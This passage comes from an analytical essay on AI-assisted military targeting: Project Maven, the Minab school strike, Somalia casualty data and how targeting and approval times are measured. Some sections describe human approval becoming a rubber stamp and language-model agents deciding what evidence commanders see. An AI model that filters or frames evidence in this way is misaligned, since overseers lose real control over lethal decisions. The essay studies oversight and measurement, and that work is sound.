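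None of these accounts establishes who gave the final approval, what that person saw or how long the approval took. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, was not involved but said he believed a human made the final decision. That would fit the normal procedure, in which lawyers and commanders review a target after Maven has processed it. The New Indian Express also notes that no reporting shows that AI chose the school by itself.

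The closest thing to a published official finding about the checks comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission. The Los Angeles Times article reports that the mission concluded US forces did not take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that it considered this worse than negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

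A more careful final approval might not have prevented the strike if the approver had only the database entry. Reviewing a false record for 30 minutes is little better than reviewing it for 30 seconds, but a few minutes with a recent photograph could have been enough. The school, unlike a missile launcher, could not be moved, and the hurry came from the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack before Iran could respond. Postponing the strike on this one building would have sacrificed some surprise but would hardly have lost the campaign.

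### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of AI targeting often argue that it makes strikes more precise. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, tested this claim against records from Airwars, a group that counts civilian casualties and also published the analysis as *Maven's dawn* (2026). US forces began using Maven's image recognition at a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after.

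Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Civilian casualties were reported in about one in seven strikes before Maven and in more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 instead of 79. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of harmful strikes rose from roughly 9 out of 64 to roughly 31 out of 153, but this change is less certain. If strikes were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

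The rules for approving strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration relaxed the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without AI.

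The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the Intercept article itself concludes that this makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The data therefore do not show that Maven killed more civilians. Shabibi's narrower point still holds, because the data also do not support the claim that Maven protected civilians. The early software was poor. According to Manson's book, its detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30% and at times below 10%, though these figures may not apply to Somalia.

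Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which AI did contribute. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost his right arm, told NPR that he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home. Two of the friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A person approved the attack, but it is unclear from the published account what the commander knew about the vehicle beyond its presence near the raid.

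Looser approval rules make it just as hard to isolate the effect of software in Iran. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. A shorter chain of command could be as much a reason for a fast campaign under those rules as Maven.

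### The dispute over approval

CSIS and Pentagon officials argue that the software removes clerical delay and leaves human judgment intact. Before Maven, drones sometimes recorded video around the clock that no analyst watched. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Using software to search those images doesn't take decisions away from people, and neither does automating the copying between systems that Cameron Stanley complained about.

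Software can also add checks. After the Minab strike, Palantir built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

But Minab is also the strongest evidence against this view. The work cut from hours to minutes included assessing whether each target served the operation's aims, which takes judgment and is not clerical work. Staff who thought Maven was checking for outdated intelligence also had less reason to check for it themselves. A tool can therefore weaken human checking without officially taking over any of it. To show that the software hasn't weakened human judgment, the Pentagon would need to report how many wrong targets its staff caught with and without it.

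Critics say that human approval is increasingly a formality. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The most direct evidence comes from the unnamed officer who checked Lavender's targets for 20 seconds each and reported having "zero added value as a human" beyond the stamp of approval.

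In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) makes an argument about AI agents that would hold even if the approver had plenty of time. These agents are language models that plan their own steps, use other software and keep track of what they have done. If a radar measures a vehicle at 45 mph and a camera measures one at 38, an agent may treat both readings as the same vehicle and report only one. If a commander asks which of several trucks carries a hostage, an agent may pick one because three cameras detected a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

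In both cases the agent has decided what the evidence means and which evidence to collect next. The commander can still refuse to strike, but only after seeing a picture the agent has put together. Davidovic concludes that using some agents to combine sensor data or manage a battle in lethal operations cannot be justified, because human judgment no longer has enough effect there. She considers a ban unrealistic and looks for another way to reduce the risks.

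One objection is that commanders have always depended on other people's interpretations. In 2003, staff who cleared a pilot's attack often could not tell what the target was. Officers who approve strikes today could also ask for the original video, if their software allows it and they have time. A person who agrees with an accurate system most of the time may be right to do so, as the ResQu model showed.

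The reply is weaker when nobody can question the system as they would an analyst. After a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks points out that investigators could not do this with a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. It is also uncertain how far Davidovic's argument applies to current wars, because she writes that there is no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management software that is her main example, has a language-model agent at its core.

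If approving each strike adds little at high speed, people could instead monitor the system and step in when it performs badly, as crews already do with automatic air defences. The War on the Rocks article partly supports this approach, arguing that militaries can't keep their present model of oversight at machine speed and will have to trust the technology more. It proposes that allied governments agree now on which decisions must stay human, and that a second AI continually challenge the targets the first recommends.

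Monitoring works best against mistakes with a common cause. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 30 are wrong because of outdated records. Twenty reviewers with one day could check a random 100 targets for almost five hours each. They would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and could then halt the strikes and search the database for the rest. If they instead spent 29 minutes on every target and caught half of the errors, they would stop 15 wrong strikes but might never notice the pattern. Auditing old classifications before the war might have protected the Minab school better than slower approval on the day of the strike.

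But if the strikes continued during the review, reviewing the sample would prevent only about three of the 30 mistakes. Some bad strikes would also not be counted as errors. A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is correctly identified but is involved in secret ceasefire talks. The strike would be lawful and the software accurate, but killing him would probably end the talks, so a person has to consider the case individually. The UN mission also judged the Minab strike by whether the United States had verified that particular target. A low error rate across the other thousand would not have met that obligation.

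## How reliably the times are measured

In 2004, auditors from the US General Accounting Office (GAO) asked US Central Command, which ran the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whether targeting had become faster. Officials there believed that the process had been more efficient overall in that invasion than in earlier wars, although extra approvals had slowed it for some targets. GAO reported that Central Command had kept no statistics on either point, so officials could not say how much time the approvals had added.

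The records it did keep were hard to combine. During the war in Afghanistan, Central Command received mission reports in at least 23 formats, and staff had to re-enter much of the data by hand. The services also defined basic terms differently. A truck that was moving when a bomb hit it counted as "mobile" in Central Command's database and as "moving" in the Navy's. The Air Force's label depended on whether there was video from the weapon.

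GAO ran into the same problem when it compared bombing in Kosovo and Afghanistan. It defined an attack as one aircraft dropping one or more weapons on one aim point, and found that destroying or damaging a target took fewer attacks in Afghanistan than in Kosovo. The services would not endorse this result because each counted attacks differently. Timing strikes is harder than counting them, because everyone has to agree on when a strike starts and ends. GAO recommended a single information system with standard measures of bombing operations, and the Department of Defense agreed at least partly with all of its recommendations.

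GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, published in April 2025, examines the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the services, for which the department had requested more than $1.4 billion in a single year. The auditors found a gap similar to the one from twenty-one years earlier: the department still had no framework for tracking progress towards its goals, and officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed. GAO's web page lists all three recommendations as open.

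The goal had also become harder to time. The effort began with the slogan "every sensor-to-every shooter", which a senior Air Force official told the auditors people now largely regard as unrealistic. Later Pentagon briefings describe a broader aim of better decisions, which may well be more sensible but can't be measured as a length of time.

A newer audit, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), covers Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's shared data network. The audit's two recommendations are about the schedule for equipping units and the total cost. The Army's testers write detailed evaluation reports after trials of the network, so the Army may have better timing data than its officers have quoted in public.

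### Different starts and finishes

In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, whose Pentagon office runs the Maven Smart System, gave Congress two figures for how much faster targeting became in the war with Iran. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, credits Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also writes that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the region fell from weeks to hours. These claims imply very different speedups. For example, going from two days to 10 seconds is a more than 17,000-fold reduction, while going from two weeks to five hours is a 67-fold reduction. Both claims could be true if they describe different tasks, but Stanley does not define when the timing starts or ends for either one.

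*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting point can matter. It describes a computer simulation in which a swarm of two flying drones and a ground vehicle guards a stretch of coast against a small intruding aircraft. Radar and a radio detector must first both indicate a possible threat. A camera must then confirm it, and a supervisor must authorise a response before the software sends a drone to intercept.

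In 20 runs, the time from first detection to the release of the intercept mission averaged 12.2 seconds. An acoustic sensor detected the intruder first, although the software did not use it to decide whether there was a threat. When the researchers switched that sensor off, the average fell to 5.4 seconds because the clock started later, at the radio detector's first signal. The rest of the sequence took just as long as before, so the lower average does not mean that the swarm responded faster.

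Most published times also stop at the order, the shot or the impact, so they leave out damage assessment, the last step in the targeting sequence. This step can be slow, and a force that strikes within ten minutes might need a day to learn whether it missed. In the 1991 Gulf War, staff assessed the damage to only 41% of the strategic targets that GAO analysed, and in Iraq in 2003 the assessments could not keep up with the bombing.

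### Human time left out

The 12.2 seconds include no time for a human decision. Borghoff and colleagues set the authorisation delay to zero to measure the software alone, and they state in a note under their results that they left out human deliberation by design.

They then added a delay between the first confirmed threat and the supervisor's answer. The average rose to 17.2 seconds with a 5-second delay and to 22.2 seconds with a 10-second delay, when the supervisor accounted for 45% of the total. With a 20-second delay, the software released no mission in any of the 20 runs. The camera could see the intruder for only about 8.5 seconds and each confirmation expired after 10 seconds, so an answer had to arrive within about 18.5 seconds.

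The zero-delay result therefore leaves out the approval delay, which can determine whether the swarm responds at all. The three-minute review in the earlier queueing example is almost ten times as long as this swarm allows. Borghoff and colleagues suggest choosing the expiry time with the expected human decision time in mind. However, their supervisor was a script, so the experiment shows the effect of a given delay but not how long a person would need to decide.

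### Best cases and averages

Fast strikes are more memorable than ordinary ones, which is probably why people still repeat the B-52's 19 minutes and the Army's claim that times fell from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The fastest time also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose strike times average an hour and follow the exponential distribution, as review times did in the earlier queueing model. The fastest of 10 strikes would take 6 minutes on average, and the fastest of 50 would take 72 seconds, even though the force was no faster. The weapon's flight time limits how far the record can fall, but a campaign with more strikes would still tend to have a shorter fastest time.

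Favourable conditions can also skew the times from a whole trial. GAO reported that evaluators judged the communications links of the Army's new network resilient and effective after a test in January and February 2026, but noted that the test had not stressed them to their full capacity. They planned later tests with degraded and interrupted connections. Times from the earlier test would reflect the network's performance under favourable conditions.

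An average can hide slow decisions even when it includes every case. In a 1998 experiment, Army helicopters worked with Navy and Marine units against a simulated attack by North Korean special forces in boats. Networking the helicopters cut the average decision time from 43 minutes to 23, according to GAO. An average of 23 minutes could come from ten decisions of about 23 minutes each, or from seven of 5 minutes and three of 65. The three slow decisions might come too late to stop a fast boat.

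The same problem applies to the overloaded approver in the earlier model, who took 30 minutes on average to answer. Half of the answers would arrive within 21 minutes, but one in ten would take longer than 69. An officer planning to strike mobile launchers needs to know about the slowest tenth, because launchers are most likely to escape during those waits.

### Targets per day and minutes per target

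CSIS cites an unnamed official's claim, taken from Katrina Manson's book on Maven, that large language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. Manson is also the source for GZERO Media's report that the number of targets rose from 1,000 a day to 5,000. The two claims probably refer to the same improvement. If so, the fivefold increase was in the number of targets per day, and each target may have taken as long as before.

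Central Command also told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from a series of Pentagon experiments. The 18th Airborne Corps reported processing 55 targets a day during a real operation. That averages one every 26 minutes, but each target could have taken much longer if the staff worked on several at once. By Little's law, they could have finished 55 a day with each target taking eight hours from start to finish, if about 18 were in progress at any time.

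GAO reports that the corps' officials thought they might reach 5,000 targets a day in future with better AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Project Maven now claims 5,000 in a single day, while GZERO Media presents the number as a capacity. None of the three sources explains whether a headquarters has processed 5,000 real targets in a day or how many of those a commander approved.

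It is also uncertain whether the totals count targets or strikes. Stanley writes that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, while Kane and Chaudhry count 13,000 strikes. Some targets need several strikes, so the two totals should differ. The auditors found much the same confusion in the Afghan records.

### Missing baselines

Sources compare the first-day total in Iran with at least two baselines. CSIS describes a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier limit at about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which would put the earlier figure at nearly 500. The improvement therefore looks about five times larger in the CSIS account, although both accounts use the same figure for 2026. CSIS acknowledges that precise data on the military's situation before Maven are not public.

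The Army's baseline for artillery has also changed. In a computer-simulated exercise in 1997, digital links cut the time to process a call for fire from 3 minutes to 30 seconds, according to a Pentagon report that GAO cites. In 2020, the Army reported a new time of under 30 seconds, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for the traditional method. The claimed improvement grew from 6-fold to at least 20-fold, mostly because the baseline was slower. The 1997 baseline may have been faster because the exercise timed fewer steps or because its soldiers were quicker than average.

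Even a reliable targeting time from an earlier war may reflect easier or harder conditions than those in a later one. GAO found that the share of attacks that damaged or destroyed mobile targets rose by 21 percentage points between Kosovo and Afghanistan. Defence officials agreed that accuracy had improved, but warned that terrain, training and limits on civilian harm also affected the result. The same factors can affect targeting times.

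### Who reports the results

Most of these figures come from people who built, bought or used the system. Stanley was defending his office's work to the committee that oversees it. The tenfold increase and the 55 targets a day appear in a GAO audit, but GAO was repeating what users had reported. The corps also told auditors that 62 software updates in ten months had produced a "600 percent improvement in software efficiency", but the published account does not define efficiency.

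A developer's figure can still be good evidence if outsiders can check it. Borghoff and colleagues tested their own design, but they published the number of runs, the spread of the times and their reasons for repeating four of their 224 attempts. They also calculated that 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%. They had blamed some extreme delays in an earlier set of recordings on the camera's confirmations, until an audit traced the delays to their own test equipment. Military trials probably contain similar errors, which nobody can find from a single before-and-after figure.

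The most relevant independent review, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is secret, including its one recommendation, which remains open. The public therefore cannot tell how thoroughly the inspectors examined the system's speed, if they did at all. Kane and Chaudhry question whether the Pentagon can evaluate its AI before deploying it, and the published record gives little reason for confidence that it can.

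### Targets that never enter the average

Suppose staff detect ten targets. Crews strike five of them after 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20 minutes, an average of 15. After 40 minutes, the other five have escaped or are still waiting for approval. If each of those is counted as 40 minutes, the average for all ten is 27.5 minutes. The real average must be higher, because 40 minutes is the shortest time any of those five could have taken. The targets that escaped have no strike time.

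Slow approval can even improve the average time for completed strikes, because targets that escape during the wait don't count toward it. If the 20-minute target had also escaped while the crew waited for an answer, the average would have fallen from 15 minutes for five strikes to just under 14 for four.

The swarm simulation provides an example of this. If Borghoff and colleagues had pooled the runs from all four authorisation delays and averaged only the completed missions, the result would have been 17.2 seconds. That average would have excluded all 20 runs with the longest delay, because the swarm did not respond in any of them.

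Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for cases like these. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so that nobody knows how long they will live. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. Each time a crew strikes a target, the analyst multiplies the share of targets still waiting by

1 − d/n

where d is the number struck at that moment and n is the number that were still waiting, and still under observation, just before it. An unfinished case counts in n for as long as anyone observed it and then drops out.

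Suppose the five unfinished targets are still waiting when an exercise ends. Three have waited 40 minutes, but the other two have waited only 14 because staff detected them late.

| Minutes since detection | Still waiting and observed | Struck | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 67% |
| 18 | 5 | 1 | 53% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 40% |

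Crews strike an estimated 60% of targets within 20 minutes. Leaving out the two late targets would give 62.5%, and treating them as failures would give 50%. The median is 20 minutes, because that is when the share of targets still waiting first falls to half or less. The 90th percentile, the time by which crews have struck nine targets in ten, is known only to exceed 40 minutes.

The method assumes that the targets that drop out would have taken about as long as those that remain. This is reasonable when an exercise ends at a fixed hour, but not if staff stop recording difficult cases, which would probably have taken longer.

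A target that escapes needs different treatment, because no crew can strike it later. If the analyst treats it as unfinished, the result estimates how quickly crews would strike if targets never left, which is of little use to a commander hunting launchers. A better approach is to report what has happened to all the targets by a given time. After 40 minutes, for example, crews might have struck 50%, the approver might have refused 10%, 20% might have escaped and 20% might still be waiting. Statisticians call strikes, refusals and escapes competing outcomes, because each one rules out the others.

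### What a sound measurement would record

A headquarters could answer most of these objections by recording the time of each step for every target, including the ones it never strikes.

| Time to record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A sensor first captures the target | The start of engagement time |
| Staff or software notice it | How long it went unseen in the data |
| Staff send the request for approval | The start of decision latency |
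| The approver opens the request | The end of waiting and the start of review |
| The approver answers or sends it back | The end of decision latency, or a further round |
| The crew receive the order | The delay in passing it on |
| The weapon leaves, then hits | Engagement time to release and to impact |
| Staff confirm the effect | The length of the whole sequence |

All the computers would need the same clock. In an early version of the swarm simulation, some components used ordinary time while the sensors used simulated time, so every reading looked out of date and the safety system blocked every command. A half-minute difference between the clocks at two headquarters would be less dramatic, but it would make a claimed time of 20 seconds worthless.

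Measuring waiting and review separately would show which remedy might work. In the earlier launcher timeline with the faster link, 15 of the 30 minutes were spent waiting, which a second approver could have removed. The other 15 were spent on review, which might need better information or might be necessary as it is. Observers would have to watch some of the reviews, because a request can be open without anyone reading it.

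The record should also include the age of the evidence. Borghoff and colleagues found that their software could give a newly confirmed threat a fresh time stamp even though the camera image it was based on was about two seconds old. Two seconds matter little for a building, but the images used for the strike on the Minab school were seven years old. A time stamp for the request alone would have made that target look current.

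The published results should give the number of targets and the median and 90th percentile times for each step, separately for deliberate and dynamic targets. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the 90th percentile, because with 20 targets only the slowest two lie beyond it. The results should also count refused requests and targets that left during the wait. A list of completed missions would leave out, for example, the simulation's runs without authorisation, in which the software confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run and correctly did nothing.

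A headquarters should report approvers' errors together with their decision times. If it publishes only the times, an officer who accepts every target without checking it will appear to be the best approver, because that officer is the fastest. Organisers of an exercise can measure errors by planting targets that they know to be wrong, then counting how many of these the approver stops and how many valid targets the approver rejects.

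Armed forces have a good reason to keep some timing data secret, because an enemy launcher crew that knew the median approval time would know when to leave. But a government could give the full record to auditors with security clearance and publish only ratios, such as the share of engagement time spent on approval.

To measure how much time approval adds, an exercise needs to compare at least two approval rules, because a record of one system would not show the difference. The sensors, weapons, staff and mix of targets should be the same under each rule. One rule could require a senior officer to approve every strike, and the other could pre-authorise certain classes of target. Organisers should assign the rules to scenarios at random, and half the teams should start with each rule, so that practice does not favour either one. The Pentagon could add this test to the data-sharing experiments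 it holds about every three months. It had run twelve of them by the time of GAO's 2025 audit.

Testing both rules with the old links and then with the new ones would show how much of the gain remains when approval is required. In the earlier model, the full 27-minute gain remained at 10 requests an hour, but only 11% of it remained at 18. No published trial reports the four times needed for this calculation at a real headquarters.
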